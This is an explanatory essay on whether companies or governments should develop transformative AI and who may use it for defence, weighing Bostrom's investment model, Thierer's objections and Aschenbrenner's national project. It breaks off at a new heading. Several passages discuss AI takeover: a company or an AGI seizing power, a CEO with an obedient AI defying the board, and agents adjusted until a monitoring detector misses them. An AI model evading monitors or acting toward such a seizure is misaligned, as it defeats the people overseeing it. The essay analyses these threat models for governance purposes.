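# Who should develop transformative AI, governments or companies, and who can use it for defence

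## Building, deciding and using as three separate questions

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about who should develop it and who should be able to use it for protection, including against other AI systems. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has a model called GPT-6 Cyber that in testing found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, a web browser OpenAI does not own, according to PYMNTS in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI lets only approved security customers use the model, but it remains an open question who should be allowed to use it on which systems, and whether OpenAI should be the one to decide.

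### Terms

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, regardless of the system's abilities. Much of the literature instead discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. A system could transform the economy while remaining worse than people at some tasks, and AGI would change little if it were not widely used.

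A frontier developer is an organization that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026, private companies build the leading models. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Hong puts the same two models at the top of a separate index kept by the research institute Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models in Epoch AI's data for 2025, and universities alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

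Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's permission or safeguards. Most frontier developers therefore keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can refuse a request, record it or close the customer's account. Stanford HAI counts 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as released this way, the most common form of release that year. If someone publishes or steals the weights, the developer can no longer enforce its rules about who may use the model.

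A dual-use capability can be used for both protection and attack. An engineer who wants to repair a browser flaw and an intruder who wants to exploit it must both find it first, and they search in much the same way. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model was skilled at such work, and gave it to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. Yet *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, cites reports from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, presumably to prepare offensive operations. If those reports are right, software defenders and a likely attacker of networks were both using Mythos within the same few months.

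### What "who leads" runs together

Leadership on transformative AI involves at least three questions: who pays for the system and owns it, who decides whether to train and release it, and who may use it and on whose behalf. Debates about who should lead tend to treat these as one question. An essay in the Cairo Review similarly argues that the word "nationalization" obscures separate matters of custody, release authority, access and final decision rights, and that the contest in Washington has already moved from ownership to authority.

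Ownership can itself be split, since a state may own parts of some layers of the AI supply chain and not others. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) identifies four layers: chips and the equipment that makes them, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. Even within public programmes, those who supply the money or resources often do not direct the work. In the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, the government offered researchers computing power and models, mostly donated by private firms including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Anthropic. New York's Empire AI works almost the other way round, in that the state financially backs a computing centre while scientists at partner universities guide the technical decisions.

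Decisions about training also need to be treated separately from decisions about release, because some of the danger arises before any customer sees the model. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that even if a developer uses a model only internally, a thief could steal its weights or the developer's own staff could misuse it. A rule that covers only release would miss both risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed this in an essay at the end of November 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek az emberi kontroll* (2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments even for unreleased models. Under his plan, the authorities could also stop training or deployment above certain capability thresholds wherever adequate safety guarantees are missing, without first having to identify an imminent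 threat. Shareholders would still own the company, but the state would make the final decision on what it trains and releases.

Cloud providers, as well as developers and regulators, may have some control over whether a model is released. Frontier companies rent much of their computing power from a few large cloud providers, and The Cairo Review suggests that effective control could end up divided among laboratories, cloud providers and governments. A cloud provider can warn about a model or decline to host it without owning any part of it.

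The third question is who may use a model, and on whose software. A bank may run a model over its own code, a security firm may run it over a client's code with the client's consent, and an intelligence agency may run it over a foreign network with only its own government's consent. Each needs access from the developer, but access does not include permission from the software's owner. OpenAI's vetting of customers for GPT-6 Cyber settles only who gets access. Developers can also limit what a customer does after the sale. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to US government agencies but ruled out their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

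A developer is also a user of its own model, and usually the first. Amodei's plan covers this use too. Portfolio reports that he would make a developer wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop further capabilities. The authorities could extend the wait considerably.

The answers differ across six ways of organizing development. The entries below describe a typical form of each, but particular contracts and statutes will vary.

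| Way of organizing development | Who pays and owns | Who decides on training and release | Who may use it, and on whose behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated company | Investors and customers pay; the company owns the model | The company, unless a regulator has power to stop it | Customers the company accepts, for their own purposes |
| State contractor | The state pays for agreed work; the contract assigns ownership | The company runs the training; the contract may restrict release | Agencies named in the contract, for the state; others if the contract allows |
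| Company part-owned by the state | Private shareholders and a public fund | Management; the state only if its shares carry votes or special rights | The company's customers; the state on ordinary terms unless it bargains for more |
| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | The state pays and owns; the contractor employs the staff | The state sets the programme and controls release; the contractor manages the work | Agencies and researchers the state admits |
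| State project | The state | A ministry, or a board with authority in law | Government bodies, on the public's behalf |
| Joint project of several states | Member states, in agreed shares | A council of members, under an agreed voting rule | Each member separately, or only the joint body |

In company-led development, private firms own the models and decide on training and release within the law. A regulated company is the clearest example. Contractors and part-owned companies are usually public-private partnerships, in which private firms build the models and the state shares in funding, direction, ownership or access under an agreement. A government project is one that a state funds, directs and controls, whoever employs the staff. A contractor-run laboratory such as Los Alamos, the US nuclear-weapons laboratory, is therefore a government project even though a private employer pays its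 scientists. A contractor would also count as a government project if the state funded and directed its whole frontier programme, and the boundary with partnerships is not sharp.

A state can own part of an AI company without controlling how it trains its models. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds five percent of their equity. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a public fund should hold any such shares at a distance from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with voting rights capped or suspended and no special power over what the models produce. On those terms, the state would have no more say over training than a pension fund with the same non-voting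 shares. Amodei's proposal, by contrast, would let the state halt a training run without owning any of the company. Kalash also warns that a state that profits from a company may become less willing to investigate it.

State ownership also leaves open who decides. For a US government project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse key steps, particularly training new models and expanding what existing systems are allowed to do. Without such a body, the decision could fall to the president, a general or the project's director, each of whom might well decide differently from the others. A joint project between states would be harder still, because its members would have to settle whether each receives a copy of the weights or all must work through a shared facility. A state with its own copy could ignore the others'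 votes on use.

### Centralization and government control

Proposals for a government project often also propose that there be only one project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse analyses, without endorsing, a scenario in which the US government merges AGI development into a single project and takes direct control of it. Centralization, which reduces the number of frontier projects, is a separate change from government control, which gives the state more say in them.

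China combines strong state control of AI with weak centralization. The Cairo Review describes a government that steers AI companies through cybersecurity reviews, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power, while laboratories in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou compete hard with one another. The essay suggests a reason to keep this arrangement, which is that a takeover could drive out the researchers and weaken the incentives that the leading laboratories depend on. The United States in late 2026 also has several competing developers but much less formal state control over them. That control is growing without any transfer of ownership, a process often called soft nationalization. The remaining combination, a single project with little state control, is so far hypothetical. It would come about if private developers merged, or if one pulled so far ahead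 that the others gave up.

A government could also centralize AI development without buying or seizing any company. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the US government could use the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which the president can compel firms to accept national defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. With these powers, the government would claim the computing power that frontier training requires. This would come close to banning frontier training outside its own project, though companies would remain in private hands. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that people disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

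In a joint statement on the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman defended competition between companies and between nations as a counterweight to concentrated power, Portfolio reports. They also called for common standards that would require a developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing the next capability threshold. Such standards would bind every developer while still allowing several to build the technology.

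The distinction matters for judging arguments. The claim that a single project would have no domestic rival to race against is about the number of projects, and applies as much to a private monopoly as to a government ministry. The claim that companies cannot keep their model weights safe from a hostile state's spies is about the state's role. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organization RAND that preventing such theft may be impossible without government help, but a government could help three companies as well as one. Together, the two claims make a case for a single state project, but the claim about theft alone makes a case only for state help with security.

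### Defensive deployment and differential access

Defensive deployment means using a powerful AI system to reduce the harm that other AI systems or their users could do. Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else. Either can happen without the other. A developer might use its own model to find flaws in public software without sharing the model with anyone, and a hospital might get early access but lack the staff to act on what the model finds. Differential access gives defenders a head start, which is the time between their first use of a capability and attackers' access to a comparable one.

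In software security, a browser maker practises defensive deployment when it runs a model over its own code and fixes the flaws it finds. OpenAI practises differential access by restricting GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, as Anthropic did when it shared Mythos with selected defenders through Project Glasswing.

In biology, a public health laboratory could use a model to design a vaccine against a pathogen that someone else had engineered with AI. Verified access to a model already exists for a wider range of work than defence. Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and comes with every paid subscription, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification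 programmes. Anthropic says that in its own tests Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted. Capsids are protein shells that can carry gene therapies into the body, so this example is closer to medicine than to defence and shows more about how restricted access works than about how it protects people.

A developer doing AI safety research could use one model to search another for signs of deception. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project plan in advance for such automated research, with agendas that direct AI labour to safety and not just to greater capability. In safety research, differential access can mean letting outside evaluators test a model before its release. Evaluators including the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and METR, a research organization, examined Anthropic's 5.2 models before customers had them.

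The last example concerns AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions without a person approving each step. A cloud company could use a model to search its activity records for agents that open accounts, rent machines or copy files without authorization. The developer of such a detector would have reason to give it to cloud companies and network operators but not to the general public, because anyone who can query the detector can keep adjusting an agent until the detector misses it.

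## The case for development by companies

Private companies already build the leading models, and a range of writers want them to keep doing so within public rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) gives the most detailed version of this position in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He describes his model as close to the status quo and offers it for comparison with other proposals, without claiming strong conviction. His main addition is broad ownership. He argues that if enough people and governments around the world hold shares in the companies that build AGI, fewer of them will have reason to fight over it.

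### The open global investment model

The model has five parts. Companies that develop AGI sell shares widely and internationally. Legal and practical safeguards protect shareholders against expropriation, the seizure of their property by a state. The companies govern themselves more strictly than ordinary corporations. A government sets the rules for responsible development and may partner with the companies. States add international agreements as far as these prove desirable and feasible.

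Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary American company, AGI Corp. Anyone in the world could buy its basic shares, which would carry one vote each. The company could reserve shares with ten or a thousand votes for founders, or for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Rival powers could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The board would meet more often than most boards and have its own means of internal oversight. The US government could still block a product, vet technical staff to guard against spies, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. The government would also promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

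Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #132 Part 2*, went through the list and found that corporations and, at least in Google's case, widely held shares already existed, but the stronger corporate governance and the government framework did not. The industry has since moved a little closer. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, reports that the company first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, in an offering worth $81.3 billion. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that leading developers also signed an agreement with the US government in September on internal controls and outside audits. The agreement is voluntary, so it falls well short of enforceable government rules.

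Bostrom's model has two versions. In the one-company version, governments help a single developer get far ahead. They might subsidize it, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, refuse licences to everyone else, or waive competition law so that it can buy its rivals. This would centralize development without state ownership. In the several-company version, governments take none of these measures, and the situation is much more like the present.

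Bostrom leaves the choice between governments and companies open because it depends on what kind of technology AGI turns out to be. If it resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If the main danger is a superintelligent system with goals its developers did not intend, the leading developer may need to pause to test safeguards, which it can hardly do with competitors close behind. Competition also makes a company's refusal to sell a harmful product less effective, because another company may sell it instead.

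Bostrom argues against the public alternatives largely because they would take longer to set up. Company law, stock exchanges and courts already exist, while a new international body might need years of negotiation. *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique*, an overview by AISafety.info, estimates that either version of his model would take months to set up, while projects modelled on the Manhattan Project, CERN (the European physics laboratory) or Intelsat (a satellite consortium that its member states owned) would take years. These are rough guesses, because the overview combines Bostrom's opinions with its editors' judgements.

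Bostrom also argues that private investors would supply money that a public project would have to take from taxpayers, and that the companies' leaders and staff would be more likely to cooperate with a plan that leaves them in place. He thinks a laboratory modelled on CERN would find it hard to keep code and model weights from spies because its staff would come from many countries, and that it might be slower than a company. A project modelled on Intelsat would be closer to his proposal, but if only states held shares, as in Intelsat's original form, rich and influential individuals would have no personal stake in protecting it. However, the AISafety.info overview rates all three public models somewhat above his on enforcing safety standards, and rates present arrangements lowest.

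Short timelines favour companies in some ways, but the faster AI develops, the more closely Bostrom's model ties the developer to the state. He expects rapid progress to outpace ordinary regulation, so that much would depend on the judgement of whoever held the key posts, as it does with field commanders in a war. He therefore suggests regular meetings between the developer and a government task force, or officials placed inside the company, and possibly a formal partnership.

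### What a foreign shareholder gains and could lose

A foreign government that expects an American company to build AGI first could race to build its own, try to sabotage the American project, or buy shares in the company. Shares would give it part of the profits, some votes on what the company develops and sells, and the right to defend its property in US courts. The country's wealthy and powerful citizens could buy shares too, and would then lose money if their government damaged the project. Similarly, American investors with political influence would have a motive to oppose nationalization.

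Bostrom accepts that shares would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own AI projects today, though they might reduce the urgency or scale of those projects. Shares could matter more if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe, because a country that stepped back would still receive part of the proceeds.

Owning shares would not entitle a country to use the system, however. Bostrom expects that the US government might restrict sales of the most capable AI to foreigners, and perhaps even to Americans, because the technology is dual-use. A Brazilian pension fund could then collect dividends from a model that Brazilian hospitals were not allowed to use on their own software. This is a serious drawback for a government worried mainly about attack.

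The gain also depends on the host state keeping its promises. If the United States seized the company, foreign holders would lose their votes and their claim on future profits, and would have to sue for compensation. Bostrom points out that foreign owners can rely on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property. He thinks this makes shares safer than treaties, which Congress can override with a later law. In 1946, Congress cut Britain off from the nuclear technology it had helped to develop, despite wartime agreements to continue cooperating.

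Suppose a fund's stake will be worth $100 billion if the company succeeds, the chance of seizure is one in four, and the courts would award half the value. The stake's expected value if the company succeeds is then 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 50, or $87.5 billion, which is still a strong reason to hold it. But the chance of seizure would probably rise as the shares became more valuable. Bostrom thinks AGI companies could be more exposed to nationalization than weapons makers are, because they may earn enormous profits, employ few people and become central to national security. Compensation could also come late. In one of Bostrom's cases, the US military took land from the Sioux Nation in 1876–77 in breach of a treaty, and the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million only in 1980.

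He suggests several ways to make seizure less attractive. A company could keep data centres and copies of its weights abroad, so that a government that took over its headquarters would not get everything. A group of countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and American data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signals. Stopping the project would then require several countries to act together.

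One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objected that, because of Donald Trump, the United States could no longer make credible guarantees. Bostrom replied that international investors still wanted American assets and that yields on 30-year US government bonds were not especially high by historical standards. He added that if people have lost faith in American diplomacy but not in American property law, that favours relying on shares rather than treaties. The bond market is weak evidence here because it shows only that lenders expect to be repaid, while Bostrom's investors would need to believe that the US government will leave a strategically vital company alone.

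A government may not need to seize anything. Buying out the riskiest developers would cost trillions of dollars, according to Head Topics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*, which puts Anthropic alone at $1.6 trillion. The article also notes the view that legislation could achieve similar oversight for less. A government can also buy a small stake openly. CoinGape reports that Trump, asked about taking shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, said "I might" and defended the 2025 deal in which the government bought about 9.9 percent of Intel without a seat on the board. Neither legislation nor a small stake would expropriate anyone. But legislation could leave foreign investors with shares whose votes decided little, and the constitutional protection Bostrom relies on covers ownership better than control.

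### The case against government control

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer starts his argument from the abuse of state power. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, published the paper. Thierer wrote it in June, after Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed public ownership of half of each large AI company and Trump officials had begun talks with developers about shares or profit-sharing. He considers both to be forms of nationalization and rejects them for four reasons.

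Thierer's first objection to government co-ownership of AI companies is that officials must decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to pursue and which uses to accept. He thinks competition settles such questions better, and notes that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. His second objection is that companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians. His main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. President Jimmy Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to deal with the agency's problems, and Kahn concluded that it was so committed to the airlines' interests that only abolishing it would help passengers.

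Thierer's other two reasons are international competition and free speech. He argues that state direction would weaken the private investment and rivalry that he credits for America's technological lead. It would also give officials new ways to influence what AI systems tell people. He points to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. Even a small stake can give the government power over a company's decisions, as when the Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open.

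Much of this history concerns regulation of private firms rather than state ownership. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, regulated airlines but did not own them. Thierer's evidence therefore also counts against Bostrom's one-company version, in which the state would license a favoured developer and hold back its rivals. It is weaker evidence against a government laboratory that sells nothing and has no industry to protect. Thierer would rely on broad taxes and general regulation, which fits the several-company version with a light framework. He writes at length about political abuse of AI but hardly at all about catastrophic accidents. Readers who fear those most will want to know whether light rules could prevent them.

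Opposition to state ownership crosses party lines. Thierer quotes David Sacks, whom he calls Trump's AI czar, warning that nationalization would speed up the merging of corporate and government power. Mike Masnick, a critic of Trump, attacks the same idea in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026). He accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for calling Democrats socialists and then handing the federal government stakes in private companies. He objects to the stakes, but that does not commit him to Bostrom's wider scheme.

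### What companies offer for defence

Companies have the engineers who understand the most capable models. If a government took over development and many of those engineers left, it would own the models without the people best able to adapt them for defence. *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (TBPN Digest, 2026) summarizes a column by the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that a top-down state programme built the atomic bomb but the private sector built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state is far more dominant.

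Companies can also send fixes directly to their customers. Finding a flaw in a browser protects nobody until the browser's maker repairs the code and users install the update. Software companies release such updates every week, and a government agency that found the same flaw would have to pass it to them anyway. An intelligence agency may also prefer to keep the flaw secret so that it can use it against a foreign network. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos makes this a reasonable worry.

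This advantage belongs to software makers more than to AI developers. OpenAI could find flaws in Firefox but could not send the fixes to Firefox's users. A government laboratory willing to share its findings could also report flaws to Firefox's developers. The argument for companies is strongest where the AI developer already does business with the organization that needs protection, such as a bank or a cloud provider. It is weaker for a volunteer project or a small water utility that buys little. Whether companies will protect those who cannot pay is a separate question about incentives.

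The state would still be an important customer. Bostrom cites the American arms industry as a precedent. Lockheed Martin, Boeing and others are private companies, but the US government controls much of what they do because it is their main buyer, grants security clearances, places inspectors in their plants and can require them to put its orders first. The government could obtain defensive AI in the same way without owning the developer.

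### Legitimacy

Critics on the left object that private companies have no right to make decisions that everyone's safety depends on. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that society should not leave to oligarchs. He singles out Anthropic's view that regulators should block the release of a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He reads this as permission for any smaller harm, which is unfair, since a threshold for state intervention does not authorize harm below it. But Anthropic did help propose the threshold, and it has a commercial interest in where it is set.

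Higdon, in *The CEO and the Spy*, complains more generally that private control shields military and intelligence matters from democratic oversight. He adds that public money paid for much of the underlying technology, including the internet and satellite positioning. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, cites the precedent of Henry Ford's attempt in 1921 to acquire government factories and lease a dam on the Tennessee River. Congress refused, and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government body that expanded public control of the region's power.

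Bostrom replies that the alternative, a US government project, would leave 95.8 percent of people without ownership or a vote, since Americans make up about 4.2 percent of the world's population. He compares the inequality of the two arrangements using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the global coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates a lower figure, 0.90 to 0.92, for stock ownership worldwide.

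The difference is small, and Bostrom calculates it by assuming that people would hold AI shares about as widely as they hold shares in general. He acknowledges that a few people keep the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta. His calculation also combines money with influence, although in his own example some shares carry a thousand times as many votes as others. Taxes on AI profits would spread the money further, as he says, without changing who holds the votes.

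This reply is more convincing for a foreigner than for an American. Someone in Kenya cannot vote in a US election, and might gain a little influence through a fund that holds shares. An American who asks why a chief executive should make decisions that affect her life already has a vote, and would lose no influence if the government took over. Bostrom can respond that her government could still block dangerous products. The legitimacy of his model then depends heavily on the government framework, which so far consists largely of voluntary promises.

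Some critics also object to who would profit. AISafety.info reports Wei Dai's argument that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom answers that these people acted under the existing rules and governments should be reluctant to punish them afterwards. He would allow higher taxes on very large gains, but not rates close to 100 percent, which would amount to confiscation.

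### Whether shareholders could stop a seizure of power

Another LessWrong commenter asked Bostrom what would stop a company from using its AGI to take over the world, or an AGI from doing so on its own. Bostrom conceded that his model does not particularly address the second risk, and said that every governance model shares this problem. He then pointed to a "dual veto", in which both the company and the host government would have to approve a dangerous step, whereas in a government project only the government would. He suggested that the state could also watch companies closely for signs of a power grab, and noted that officials in a government laboratory might attempt one too.

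The dual veto is an advantage when a company wants to release a risky product and the government can examine it first. It helps much less when a company secretly uses a system inside its own data centres, because the government cannot veto what it does not know about. It would also fail if the leaders of the company and the government were planning the seizure together.

Bostrom's protections against expropriation make the problem harder, because data centres abroad, weights beyond American jurisdiction and promises never to nationalize would help a dangerous company resist a responsible government as much as they would protect a well-behaved company from unjustified seizure. Bostrom limits the dispersal of data centres to what security allows, but he does not explain how a government could give up much of its power to seize a company and still be able to stop it.

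Shareholders may be no better placed to restrain a chief executive. The essay *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights always rest on somebody's power to enforce them, and that a chief executive with an obedient and extremely capable AI probably would not resign because the board told him to. A commenter on the essay replies that property rights could survive, because AI systems might go on following the specifications that companies write for them, and such a specification would not simply tell the system to obey the chief executive. The outcome then depends on who can change the specification and whether anyone else would notice, which wide share ownership does not settle.

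A member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, disputed Bostrom's claim that all development models share the danger of AI takeover. The critic argued that an agreement to stop development before superintelligence would address the danger directly, because nobody would build such a system. Bostrom accepts that people who want to stop AGI should not choose his model. He thinks developers are more likely to align AI than states are to shut it down. The case for companies is much weaker for anyone who thinks the opposite.

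### Profit and speed

A company that spends six months on safety tests may lose customers to one that does not. One LessWrong critic of Bostrom's model argued that directors' duties to shareholders would push AGI companies to sacrifice safety for speed. The critic also argued that company law was designed to regulate commerce, not a technology that could determine humanity's future, and doubted that the arrangement would be temporary, as Bostrom intends, because the richest company in history could protect itself against reform.

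Bostrom's defences are only partial. US law lets directors consider more than immediate profit, and a public benefit corporation, which has a social purpose in its charter, gives them even more freedom. But being allowed to slow down does not help a company much if its competitors carry on. Another commenter pointed out that having a single company develop transformative AI would ease this pressure, since a developer without close rivals could afford expensive precautions. It would do so by removing the competition that Thierer values most.

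Bostrom answered the broader charge that profit corrupts by saying that officials and heads of charities also misuse their positions, and that critics need to show companies are worse. Events in 2026 give his argument some support. CoinGape reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic backed proposals to pace development so that safety work could keep up, while Trump rejected them and cited competition with China. The companies risked little by making public statements, and neither chief executive offered to slow down alone. Even so, a US government project under the same president might have gone faster, despite having no shareholders to satisfy.

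## The case for a national government project

Supporters of a government project object to private managers controlling a technology with the military value of a weapon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a detailed version of this argument in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He writes about superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, which he expects soon after AGI.

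### Aschenbrenner's argument

The case has five premises:

1. **Chain of command.** Superintelligence will be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first. Democracies put such weapons under elected governments, so a chief executive or a company board should not command it.
2. **Security against theft.** Foreign spies will try to steal the weights and the research behind them. Companies cannot stop a determined state without help that only their own government can give.
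3. **Management of safety.** Competition could push every company to rush through the most dangerous period. Someone needs the authority to give up part of a lead in order to solve safety problems.
4. **Deployment against extreme threats.** The country will need superintelligence to protect its infrastructure and armed forces from other people's AI.
5. **Alliance and non-proliferation.** Only a government can unite democratic allies to win the race, and then enforce limits on who else may build such systems.

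Aschenbrenner concludes that the US government should lead a single national project. He expects it to resemble a joint venture between AI laboratories, cloud providers and the government, perhaps under defence contracts. In his view, the army would not have to employ the researchers. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

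Some of the premises support such a project better than others. Aschenbrenner prefers a government chain of command. He argues that courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He is probably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days. But he weakens this argument in a footnote, where he notes that a chief executive planning a coup would not need his employees' cooperation, because AI would already do most of their work. The same systems might let a president do without the officers who could refuse an illegal order.

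Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of theft is almost enough to justify the project. He wants strict vetting, constant monitoring, limits on staff leaving and state protection of data centres. Harris and Harris (2025) show how broad the task is in *America's Superintelligence Project*, which has separate sections on hardware suppliers, software, energy, personnel and electronic emissions. However, most of these measures could protect several private companies as well as one national project.

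Aschenbrenner's safety argument for a government project is that ordinary regulation would be too slow for some urgent decisions. He imagines developers who see ambiguous signs that their next system might be dangerous and want to delay training by three months. Intelligence reports then indicate that China has stolen the current weights and is racing ahead. He admits he is not confident that a government project would handle this decision well either. A regulator with the power to halt training, as Amodei proposes, could also make the decision if it had good information and could act within days.

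The premise about defence is strongest where the threat is military. Aschenbrenner's examples include superhuman hacking, engineered pathogens and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy America's nuclear forces before it could use them. Companies can help fix software without a national project, as Anthropic and its partners did with Mythos. But no company could decide how to protect nuclear forces, and few people would want a company to make that decision.

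Aschenbrenner suggests modelling the alliance on the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on nuclear weapons during the Second World War. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain. Other countries, including non-democracies, would receive a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on dual-use applications. The precedent may worry potential partners, because Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear technology in 1946.

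### What he predicts and what he recommends

Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting that the state will take over AI development, whether or not anyone likes it. He compares this change to the early weeks of the Covid pandemic, when Congress went from doing little to approving spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP. A frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure on its own, could have the same effect. He expects the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028.

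By late 2026 the US government had become more involved, through a voluntary agreement on audits and talk of buying shares, but several private companies were still competing to build the best models. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls depart from the security response he expected. It rates his forecasts about computing and energy above those about politics. He could still be right, since his forecast period runs to 2028.

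A takeover could happen as predicted and still be a bad idea. Aschenbrenner argues for it separately, calling the project the only sane option. The prediction does affect his advice on timing, because if the state is going to take over anyway, he would rather it had a few years to prepare.

According to Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current path. The remark is notable given his position, but it is weak evidence because he gave no reasons and OpenAI went on building its models privately. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that the AI industry would bring nationalization on itself by eliminating white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military.

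### The Commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made the AGI programme the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked Congress to have the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the US defence ordering system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

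Neither step would give the state ownership of a laboratory or merge the existing ones, and neither concerns safety. The Commission also defines AGI loosely. It includes systems that equal humans in every cognitive area, but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard, so Congress could find it hard to tell when the programme had reached its goal.

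Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) the following February that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. His version is therefore closer to a public-private partnership than to Aschenbrenner's merged project. When Axios asked about people losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks but answered mainly that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government, which does not address the possibility that neither could control it.

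At that point Congress was mostly occupied with budget legislation, and the commissioners were still promoting the report. A year after the original proposal, USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) did not include the AGI programme among its public items. One of the 28 recommendations, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified, so the Commission may have returned to the subject in private. Its public recommendations included tracking technology on advanced chips and a rule that would let Chinese customers rent the most powerful chips through the cloud but not buy them. The Commission also proposed a government-owned, contractor-operated factory for drones and other unmanned vehicles, but did not publicly propose anything similar for AI. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists AI, chips and data security as the main subjects of the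 Commission's 2026 report.

### How the Manhattan Project divided the work

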